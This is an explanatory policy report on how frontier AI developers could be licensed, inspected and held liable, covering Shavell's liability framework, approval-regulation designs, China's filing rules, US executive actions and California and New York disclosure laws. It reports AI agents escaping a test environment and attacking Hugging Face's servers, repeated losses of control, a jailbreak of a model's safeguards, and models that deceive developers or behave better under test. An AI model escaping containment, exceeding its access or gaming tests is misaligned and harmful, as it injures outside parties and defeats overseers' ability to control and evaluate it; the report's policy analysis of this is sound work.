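# Licensing and inspecting AI developers: how a safety regulator can be designed, and what its own incentives do to it

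## Why AI developers might be regulated before harm occurs

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write software, answer questions on almost any subject and, as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer without a person approving each step. People in the field call them frontier models, and the companies that train them are frontier developers. Several laws define frontier models by the computation used in training and set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

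A government that wants an AI developer to be careful has two broad methods. It can leave the company to run its business but make it pay when someone gets hurt, which is called liability. Or it can set conditions that the company must meet in advance, and give an agency the power to license, inspect or order audits. Most dangerous activities fall under both. A driver, for example, needs a licence before taking a car onto the road and also has to pay for any damage he causes. The design of an agency for AI developers matters only if liability is not enough, so this report compares the two methods before discussing what the agency may refuse, what it can find out and whom it ends up serving.

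### Why a developer may take too little care

A frontier model can harm people who never dealt with its developer. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Hugging Face had to find the intruders and shut them out. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and a company that does not bear the cost has little reason to spend money to prevent it.

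Liability hands the cost back to the company, at least in part. Suppose a safety measure costs *c* and lowers the chance of an accident by Δ*p*, and the accident would do harm *H*. Society gains from the measure whenever *c* is less than Δ*p* × *H*. The company does a different sum. It pays only if victims sue and win, which happens with some probability *q*, and it cannot pay more than its assets, *A*. The measure is worth its while only if *c* is less than

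Δ*p* × *q* × min(*H*, *A*)

where min(*H*, *A*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Some invented figures show the size of the gap. An accident would do $100 billion of damage, the developer could pay $20 billion at most, and the measure halves the yearly chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5%. Society should be willing to spend up to $500 million a year on it. The developer saves at most $100 million a year in expected damages, and only $50 million if it has even odds of escaping a suit. If the measure costs $200 million, a developer that looks only to its profits leaves it out. Where the harm is small next to the assets and a suit is certain, the two sums coincide and liability does the job alone.

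Competition raises *c*. A developer that pauses for two months to test a model pays for wages and electricity, and it also loses customers to competitors that did not pause. Losing customers hurts the company but mostly not society, since the competitors gain them. So a developer facing competition can test too little even if it would have to pay for every dollar of harm. A rule that binds all the competitors removes much of this cost because none of them can win customers by skipping the test, though a competitor in a country without the rule still can.

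### Liability after harm against regulation before it

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, wrote the standard comparison of liability and regulation. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), he identified four conditions that determine which method suits an activity: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm in full, whether it would be sued at all, and how much each method costs to administer. He concluded that societies had made broadly sensible choices, relying mainly on liability for everyday accidents and on direct constraints for serious hazards to health or the environment. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts the conditions into a formal model. In the model, regulation fails to produce the right level of care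 because the regulator knows too little about the risk, and liability fails because companies may escape suit or be unable to pay for the harm. Either method can work better than the other, and using both is generally better than using one.

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. Reuters reported in *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* that this was the first such suit by a state. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported those cases itself, and they are not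 80 confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK pointed out in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance, a doctrine against conduct that harms a whole community. No court has yet ruled on the claims. In the Associated Press report *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

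Developers know more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability over regulation on this point. A developer trains the model, holds the logs and knows which protections its staff removed for an experiment. Officials who write a rule from outside will require too much in some places and too little in others, whereas a company that expects to pay for harm can use everything it knows to choose its precautions. California's investigation shows how wide the gap in knowledge is. The Attorney General's Office complains that its subpoenas brought in little beyond public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (OpenAI denies stonewalling). The count of 80 incidents is higher than anything OpenAI had made public or outside researchers had found, according to the state's account in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

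A developer can know more than the state about its own systems and still miss dangers, though. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. NPR reported that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Liability gives a company reason to look for dangers only to the extent that it expects to pay for the harm. It may also give the company a reason not to look, since a plaintiff can use a memo that records a known danger. So Shavell's first condition favours liability only where the threat of payment is strong enough to make the developer use its advantage in knowledge.

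Whether a developer could pay for the harm it causes depends heavily on the size of the accident. According to CalMatters, a news organisation that covers California's government, state law counts a single event as catastrophic if it could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage through a cyberattack or an autonomous system. The largest developers could probably survive a billion-dollar judgment. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites an August report that put AI-related venture capital in California at $366 billion for 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers spend venture money on chips and salaries, however, so the total is a poor guide to what a plaintiff could collect. The attacks that Bonta warns of, on power grids, hospitals and financial institutions, could cost far more than a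 billion dollars, and a smaller developer with a capable model would run out of money much sooner. Inability to pay is therefore a weak reason to regulate against harm on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, but it becomes a strong one for disasters, especially those that kill people, since no payment restores the victim.

The more immediate problem seems to be that developers can escape being sued. A victim that cannot identify its attacker has nobody to sue, and Hugging Face was in that position for some days. Reuters reported that developers have disclosed other breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. A developer may also escape suit when the harm is spread thinly. If agents slow a million websites for a minute each, no single owner has lost enough to hire a lawyer. An attorney general can partly address this by suing on behalf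 of the public as a whole. But by the time Bonta sued, there had been one conspicuous attack and a long run of incidents that hardly anyone outside OpenAI had heard of.

Judges can in principle make up for a low chance of suit by awarding more in the cases they hear, up to the value of the company's assets. The statutory penalty in the California case is far below that limit. The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so if a court counted each of the 80 incidents once against the two named OpenAI entities, the penalty would be $400,000. A court might count far more violations, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could be much more.

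It is less clear whether administrative cost favors regulation or lawsuits. A regulator has to check every company all the time, while courts spend money only after something has gone wrong. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* concludes from this difference that very unlikely events suit the tort system, under which victims sue for damages, because writing and enforcing rules is slow and expensive. The same text treats companies too poor to pay damages as a reason for regulation. In frontier AI these two considerations conflict, because the rarest accidents are also the ones most likely to exceed a developer's assets. There are few frontier developers to supervise, which keeps the cost of regulation down, and litigation is expensive too. Eight states are suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, private plaintiffs have filed more than 30 suits over a single mass shooting in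 British Columbia, and 15 other states have told the company to preserve its Hugging Face records. The Federal Trade Commission also has an industry-wide investigation open, and such investigations can take years, as Myrow (2026) noted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*.

The remedy that California wants also blurs the line between the two methods. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and install other safeguards, and that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents, could yield a fuller account of what happened. Such an order would be a safety rule that applies to one company. Courts in toxic-injury and medical cases have likewise become what *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* calls "little regulatory agencies". The advantage of a lawsuit is that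 it can start quickly, since Bonta needed no new statute and filed within four months of the attack. But the order would not bind Anthropic or Meta, both of which have said that their own systems broke into places they should not have. A settlement before trial could also keep most of the documents out of public view. And part of the case rests on OpenAI's public assurances about safe testing, so a developer that had made no such assurances would be harder to sue on that ground.

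Judged by the four conditions, liability has a real but limited role. It makes use of what developers know, but it weakens as accidents become larger or harder to trace. Shavell's joint use of rules and liability fits that pattern. Rules set a minimum level of care that applies even when victims can't sue or developers can't pay, and liability gives developers a reason to deal with dangers they see that the rules don't cover.

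### What regulation before harm can consist of

The main ways of regulating AI differ a good deal in how much power they give the state, though people often debate them publicly as if they were a single proposal.

| Instrument | What it involves | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The activity is unlawful without permission, which an agency may refuse, condition or withdraw | A pilot may not fly passengers until the aviation authority grants a licence |
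| Registration | The company files information before acting, and the agency has no general power to refuse | A founder files a new company's name and address; the clerk does not judge the business plan |
| Inspection | Public officials with legal powers of access examine what the company does | A health officer walks into a restaurant kitchen and opens the refrigerators |
| Audit | An outside body checks whether the company did what a law or its own policy demands | An accounting firm checks a listed company's books |
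| Disclosure | The company publishes or reports information, and others decide what to make of it | A food manufacturer prints the ingredients on the packet |

Unlike registration, disclosure or an audit, a licence requires officials to approve an activity before it can go ahead (the next section covers how they might decide). Registration and disclosure mainly give the state and the public information they lacked. An audit in AI would usually check a developer against its safety framework, the document setting out how it assesses and limits severe risks.

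The Hugging Face attack shows why the choice of regulatory tool matters. It arose from internal use, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without release. A licence required only for release would not have covered it. An inspector with access to the test environment might have noticed the limited monitoring, and an auditor might have checked OpenAI's assurances about its sandboxes (the closed environments where it tests models) against how they worked. A duty to report earlier losses of control could have warned outsiders. None of these three measures would have been certain to prevent the attack, and all of them depend on people who can understand what they are examining.

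Much of the current discussion goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper by 24 researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It argues that frontier models pose three problems that ordinary product rules handle badly. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go undetected. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. The capabilities can also spread quickly to people who get around the safeguards. All three are reasons to regulate before harm occurs, because by the time a court hears the case, too many people may have the model for it to be recalled.

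Anderljung and colleagues proposed three things: a process for setting and updating safety standards, visibility for regulators into what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply. Visibility meant registration, reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers. These measures bear on Shavell's question of who knows more, since what the state knows depends partly on what the law lets it ask for. For compliance, they thought voluntary certification was a useful start but probably not enough. They considered giving an authority the power to punish violations, or requiring a licence to release frontier models and perhaps to develop them. Their proposed minimum standards were risk assessments before release, scrutiny by outside experts, release decisions based on the assessed risk, and continued monitoring after release.

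"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper, acknowledged that rules could stifle innovation or arrive too late. It also acknowledged that its definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a statute, and suggested training computation as a rough first filter. The paper said that the models then in use did not yet seem to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety, but it listed offensive cyber ability and evasion of human control among the capabilities to watch for. Three years later, AI agents that had escaped their containment were attacking another company's servers, though the damage stayed far below a catastrophe.

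The US Congress was still drafting legislation in December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on incident reporting and audits. The major developers' safety agreement with the White House was non-binding. California had gone further, setting a 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents and preparing a registry of AI auditors. According to CalMatters, a state panel that included Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the 2023 paper, recommended in November licences for the auditors and a power to order emergency shutdowns.

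## Licensing: deciding who may train or release a model

No American statute requires a licence to train or release an AI model, although in June 2026 the federal government forced one company to withdraw its best models and persuaded another to hold back a launch. A legislature that wanted a regular licence would first have to choose which activity to license. Months can pass between a developer buying its chips and the public getting the model, and the danger changes during that time.

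### Which activity needs permission

A regulator could require a licence as early as the hardware stage, because training a frontier model takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. A US Senate bill from the 2023–24 Congress would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee chips and rented cloud computing as well as frontier models. Officials who license hardware learn who has the means to train a dangerous model, but they don't learn anything about the model itself.

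A licence for the developer would work like a bank's charter. The agency examines the company's security, staff and safety framework, and a company that passes can release models without separate approval for each. This avoids delays, but the agency might never examine a model that turns out to be dangerous.

If each training run needs a licence, the agency must decide before the model exists, when the developer can only forecast what the model will be able to do. The evidence is much better at release, because there is a finished model to test. But by then thieves may have copied the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are all anyone needs to run it), and the developer's staff may have used the model for months. A licence for internal use would cover that period, which is when the Hugging Face attack happened. But outsiders can't see when employees start using a new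 model, so the agency would depend on logs, inspectors and whistleblowers to detect violations.

### From application to withdrawal

Most proposals for AI licences borrow from the regulation of medicines. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use the term "approval regulation" for a regime in which a company must test its product and an agency uses the results to decide whether the company may go further. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles new medicines this way. The regime needs both the required test and the agency's veto, because a company could sell a product that failed if there were no veto, and the agency would have little to base a veto on if there were no required test.

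Approval regulation requires the company to prove its product is safe, instead of requiring the state to prove it is dangerous. This matters most when there is little evidence either way, because an untested product then stays off the market. American drug law adopted this rule after a disaster in 1937, when the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid version of a common strep medicine that it had checked only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for AI approval, opens with this case. The law of 1938 required companies to submit evidence of safety but gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse. Amendments in 1962 extended this to 180 days and introduced clinical trials of effectiveness as well as safety.

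For the procedure itself, Salvador draws mainly on the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A developer that plans a training run above a large compute threshold would go through four stages:

1. Before training, it applies for a Training Authorization. It files the model's details, a timetable and an estimate of how the model's capabilities will grow, and the regulator verifies that the agreed safety and security measures are in place.
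2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides draw up a Certification Basis. The regulator lists each requirement for legal deployment, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets it.
3. After training come the experiments, and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. If the model meets the requirements, the regulator issues a deployment card. This sets the conditions of legal deployment and the safety and security measures that must continue afterwards.

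Writing the requirements before the final results are in makes it harder for either side to adjust the standard to suit the model. But according to Salvador, two of the main unsolved problems are writing a set of requirements complete enough to guarantee that a model is ready and designing reliable experiments for each requirement.

Conditions allow an agency to approve a model it would otherwise refuse. The agency might limit a model with strong hacking skills to companies that defend computer networks, or require the developer to watch for misuse. Conditions are harder to enforce once the product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 follow-up studies. Five years later, the makers had fulfilled 26 of those promises. But an agency still has some leverage over a company that will need approval for another product.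 New drugs earn more than old ones, so even a profitable drug company wants the regulator to think well of it. The same should be true of AI developers, who replace their leading models several times a year and will soon need the next approval.

Whether a model can be withdrawn depends on how the developer released it. If the model runs on the developer's computers and customers use it over the internet, the developer can shut it off within hours. If the developer has published the weights, people around the world have copies that no order can recall. An agency should therefore want stronger evidence before it approves the release of weights.

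### When a passed test justifies approval

How good does a test have to be before an agency can rely on it? The answer depends on how many of the submitted models are dangerous and on how much worse a wrongful approval is than a wrongful refusal. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *B* the benefit of releasing a safe model and *H* the harm from releasing a dangerous one. Approval pays when the expected benefit, (1 − *p*) × *B*, exceeds the expected harm, *p* × *H*, which is the same as

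*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose the harm is 100 times the benefit. Then approval pays only if *p* is below 1/101, or just under 1%. Suppose also that 2% of submitted models are dangerous, and that the test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. All these figures are invented. With no test the agency should refuse everything, because 2% is above the limit. With the test, 1,000 applications come out like this:

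| Test result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that a model with this result is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 4 | 882 | 0.45% |
| Fail | 16 | 98 | 14% |

The agency should approve the models that pass and refuse those that fail. If one safe release is worth 1 unit, the 886 approvals bring 882 units of benefit and 400 of harm, a net gain of 482. Approving all 1,000 would have meant a net loss of 1,020. Still, 98 of the 114 refused models are safe. Developers who complain that the agency has blocked a harmless product will usually be right, even when the agency is doing its job well. (Officials have reasons of their own to fear one error more than the other, which a later section takes up.)

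The result depends on how good the test is and how many of the submitted models are dangerous. If the test catches only 40% of dangerous models, 12 of them pass along with the 882 safe ones, and a model that passes has a 1.34% chance of being dangerous. That is lower than the 2% chance before testing but still too high for approval, so the agency again refuses every model. The test has to catch about 56% of dangerous models before passing it helps a developer get approval. If 5% of submissions are dangerous instead of 2%, a model that passes the original test has a 1.16% chance of being dangerous, and the agency should refuse it.

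A developer can also undermine a good test by choosing which results to submit. If it may run the test four times and submit only the best result, and errors are independent across runs, a dangerous model has a 59% chance of passing at least once, and the chance that a model that passes is dangerous rises to 1.19%. An agency therefore needs to know about every test, including the failures. Drug regulators mostly do, because a company has to register a drug with the FDA before trying it on people, and the hospitals and outside scientists who take part in a trial know about it. AI developers test their models in-house, so an agency may not learn about the tests a model failed.

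### Where AI differs from drugs

Nobody knows the numbers that go into this calculation for a real frontier model, and Carpenter and Ezell suggest that this may be the biggest obstacle to drug-style approval. A drug regulator has a fair idea of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, which doctors know how to define and measure, and a trial with enough patients shows how often it happens. There is no such record for estimating how often an AI catastrophe would happen. Testers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and they tend to try what they have already thought of. The paper compares this to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better under test than in use, as the next section discusses.

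Unlike a drug molecule, a model can change after it is approved. The developer or a customer can train it further on new data, or connect it to software that lets it act on its own, and either change can make it more dangerous. The law has to say how large a change requires a new approval. If every change does, the agency will receive more applications than it can handle, but if few do, an approved model can become something that nobody has tested. Companies that build products on a model raise a similar problem, because their choices affect its safety but the original developer has most of the information about it.

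A drug that fails its trials is shelved and rarely hurts anyone, but a model that fails its test still works. Someone could steal it, or it could escape the developer's test environment. This is the best reason to begin licensing before training, as Salvador proposes, even though the evidence at that point is poor.

An approval system also needs a way to catch companies that never apply. It is hard to sell an illegal drug as ordinary medicine because doctors won't prescribe it and insurers won't pay for it. AI has no equivalent check, but large training runs use so much computing power that the owners of data centres can notice them. Carpenter and Ezell think the method works best with a handful of big developers, which is a problem for competition. A small laboratory can't easily pay for months of testing and a compliance department, and established companies may welcome a rule that keeps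 it out (a later section covers this). Exempting small developers would help them enter the market, but this works only while dangerous models are expensive to train, and better algorithms keep lowering that cost. The agency may have no power over foreign developers.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval regulation might not exist yet, but they don't rule it out for later. Drug approval took decades to develop. The first federal law, in 1906, let officials inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but not block them before sale. They suggest that AI regulation could develop the same way, with regulators learning what to measure from required reports and incident records. They acknowledge that learning from accidents works badly if society can't recover from the first serious one. The case for giving regulators a veto now therefore depends on how likely someone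 thinks such an accident is, which the available tests can't settle.

### China's filing requirement

China has vetted some AI services before release since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect. A company that offers the public a service able to influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This is formally closer to registration than to a licence, but in practice companies wait for the authorities to accept the filing before they launch, so the authorities can block a release by not accepting it.

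A technical standard from February 2024 sets thresholds for the test. Companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The service must decline at least 95% of the questions it should decline and no more than 5% of those it should answer. These last two limits set a maximum rate for each of the two errors in the calculation above.

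These questions mostly concern what a chatbot writes, including whether it undermines state power or "core socialist values". They are a poor guide to whether a model can break into a power company's network. The Measures also don't cover development or internal use if the company offers no service to the Chinese public. China's system shows that a government can run a pre-release check for a whole industry and still have a busy AI sector, but it provides much less evidence about whether an agency can detect the dangers that frontier licensing is meant to prevent.

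### The American order and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

The American arrangement began as a voluntary one. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It instructs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

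Lawyers noticed early that the order created much of what a licensing agency would need. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form, but points to its classified benchmarks and government-managed review before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. The order also gives no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

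The main dispute during drafting was over delay. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May version allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House called off a signing planned for 21 May over worries about American competitiveness. It later settled on 30 days. Suppose, in the earlier example, that a newer model replaces each release after 180 days, and that each day of review removes a day of a model's benefit without reducing its harm. A 30-day review then removes a sixth of the value of the 882 approved safe models, or 147 units, and cuts the net gain from 482 to 335. A 90-day review removes 441 units and leaves a gain of only 41. This exaggerates the loss, since customers can still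 use the previous model during the review, but the industry's objection to 90 days was serious.

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a different power. Anthropic had just launched Claude Fable 5, a public model with added safeguards, built on its more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and cited national security. The letter ordered the company to end all access to both models by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for all customers that day, saying it had to do so to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter. The government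 therefore caused the suspension, although its order covered only foreign nationals.

The reason for the order is less certain because the letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports the government's claim that a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found the method. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but the government has not published evidence against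 it.

Commerce let some trusted American organisations regain access to Mythos 5 in late June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. He told the company in a letter seen by Reuters that exporting the models no longer required a licence, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releases of these and future models. Neither side explained what had changed technically, so outsiders can't tell whether the suspension made anyone safer.

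On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI opened its new GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these events amount to licensing without a statute. It says the administration now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. It adds that the administration reportedly finished the details of the voluntary framework in August and declined to publish them. The Center warns that an administration could use such a power to favour one company over another, or one political party's access over its opponent's.

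The claim is strongest for Fable. For nearly three weeks Anthropic could not lawfully give foreigners access without a licence, and it regained the right after officials approved the model. GPT-5.6 is a weaker case, because OpenAI complied with a request rather than an order. The Center infers that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. That motive is plausible, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly disliked the arrangement, but it remains an inference. The government has shown that it can block a release, and at least one company has behaved as though it needed approval. Developers still have no published test to prepare for, no fixed procedure after a refusal and no clear route of appeal. A licensing statute would normally provide all three, so someone can object to the present practice and still favour licences.

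### An agency's refusal or a judge's order

Several members of Congress want to replace these ad hoc arrangements with law. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that would ban deployment unless the developer joined an evaluation programme and handed over code, training data and weights on request, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

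Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced with Mike Lawler on 10 November, comes close to drug-style approval. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes its terms. Before first releasing a covered model, or deploying one after a substantial modification, a developer would give the NSA access to it and information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by 30, to look for capabilities that enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally deploy only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

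That last provision addresses the objection about delay as the 1938 drug law did, and it has the same weakness. An agency with too few staff will let models through unexamined. Without a deadline, the same agency would hold up safe models indefinitely, so the provision shifts the harm of understaffing from developers to the public. The bill also ties the review to release and deployment, so an experimental model running in a company's own tests would escape review unless the Commerce Department's regulations define deployment to include internal use.

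Anthropic says it supports a statutory power to block unsafe deployments, and has circulated a draft bill that leaves the final decision to a court. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that under the framework behind the draft, the rules would bind only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, so small companies could enter the market freely. The covered developers would have to test their models and let outside evaluators review them, but would not need permission to release them. The government could stop a model only to prevent a foreseeable, near-term disaster involving a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The disaster would have to cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people,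 thresholds close to California's. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, no other agency could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use on its own authority.

The two bills would treat the same evidence very differently. An approval agency that weighed harm against benefit would refuse a model that had failed the test in the example and had a 14% chance of being dangerous. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could already be on sale, and Commerce would have to convince a judge that a disaster was imminent when the odds are six to one that the model is safe. A court might accept that, given the size of the harm, but the burden of proof would lie with the government, which knows less about the model than the developer does. The June directive would almost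 certainly have failed under these rules if Anthropic's description of the jailbreak is accurate. Anthropic would have been the first to benefit from its own bill, which is a reason to read the draft carefully. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

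Requiring a judge's approval first protects against the abuse that the Center for American Progress describes. Anthropic has been fighting the Pentagon in court since February over being designated a "supply chain risk", and an official who wanted to punish the company would find it harder if he had to show his evidence to someone independent. But getting approval takes time, and once a developer has published a model's weights, no later ruling can bring them back. The Center itself proposes letting the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. The agency could then stop a dangerous release on the day it learned of it, and would have to defend the decision afterwards. The case for letting the agency act first is weaker for models that run only on the developer's computers, because a court order still works after launch.

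## What a regulator can learn about a developer

The developer holds most of the facts that an agency or judge needs to make a final decision about a model, a problem economists call information asymmetry. A regulator can learn more by reading what developers publish, collecting accident reports, hearing from employees, testing models, and requiring developers to defend their safety claims in writing. The developer has some control over what the regulator learns in each of these ways, and usually has an incentive to use it.

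### Published frameworks and model reports

California's main law on frontier AI, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, mostly requires developers to disclose information. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

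New York copied most of this. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same ten subjects but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle them, and to get the state's agreement if they want a different schedule for their internal-use summaries.

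A regulator can learn from these documents what a company plans to do, and can then hold it to those plans. California can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation for breaking their own frameworks. But Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the law doesn't specify which standards or methods a framework must contain, so a company has a reason to promise little. An investigator can check whether a company did the 50 hours of outside red-teaming it promised before every release, but there is hardly anything to check if it only promised "appropriate external testing".

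A company can also choose what goes into the summaries. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years, so the original still exists if an investigator demands it. But if the company never made an assessment, nobody can demand it and the company has no duty to send a summary of it.

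The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model that explains why they consider its risks acceptable. That is more useful to a regulator than a list of tests, because officials can dispute the reasoning. (A later section covers the EU's powers to demand more.)

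### Which incidents a developer must report

Incident reports let a regulator learn about actual events as well as the intentions described in a developer's framework. All three regimes require these reports, on different timetables. The European figures come from Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

| Regime | First report due | What follows |
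|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state publishes anonymised totals each year from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred; 24 hours for imminent danger | The state publishes anonymised totals each year from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The company sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

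The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. California and New York require a report when stolen weights or a loss of control cause death or bodily injury, when a catastrophic risk results in harm, or when a model deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A developer whose model weights are stolen does not have to report the theft if no one has been hurt yet. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that earlier drafts of SB 53 set a much lower threshold for reporting. The higher threshold saves companies work but gives governments less information.

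The attack on Hugging Face caused no deaths and far less than $1 billion in damage, so California's law did not require OpenAI to report it unless the clause on deception applies. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the hackings led Governor Gavin Newsom to ask in September for ways to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". In November, his panel of experts recommended wider reporting and shortening the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

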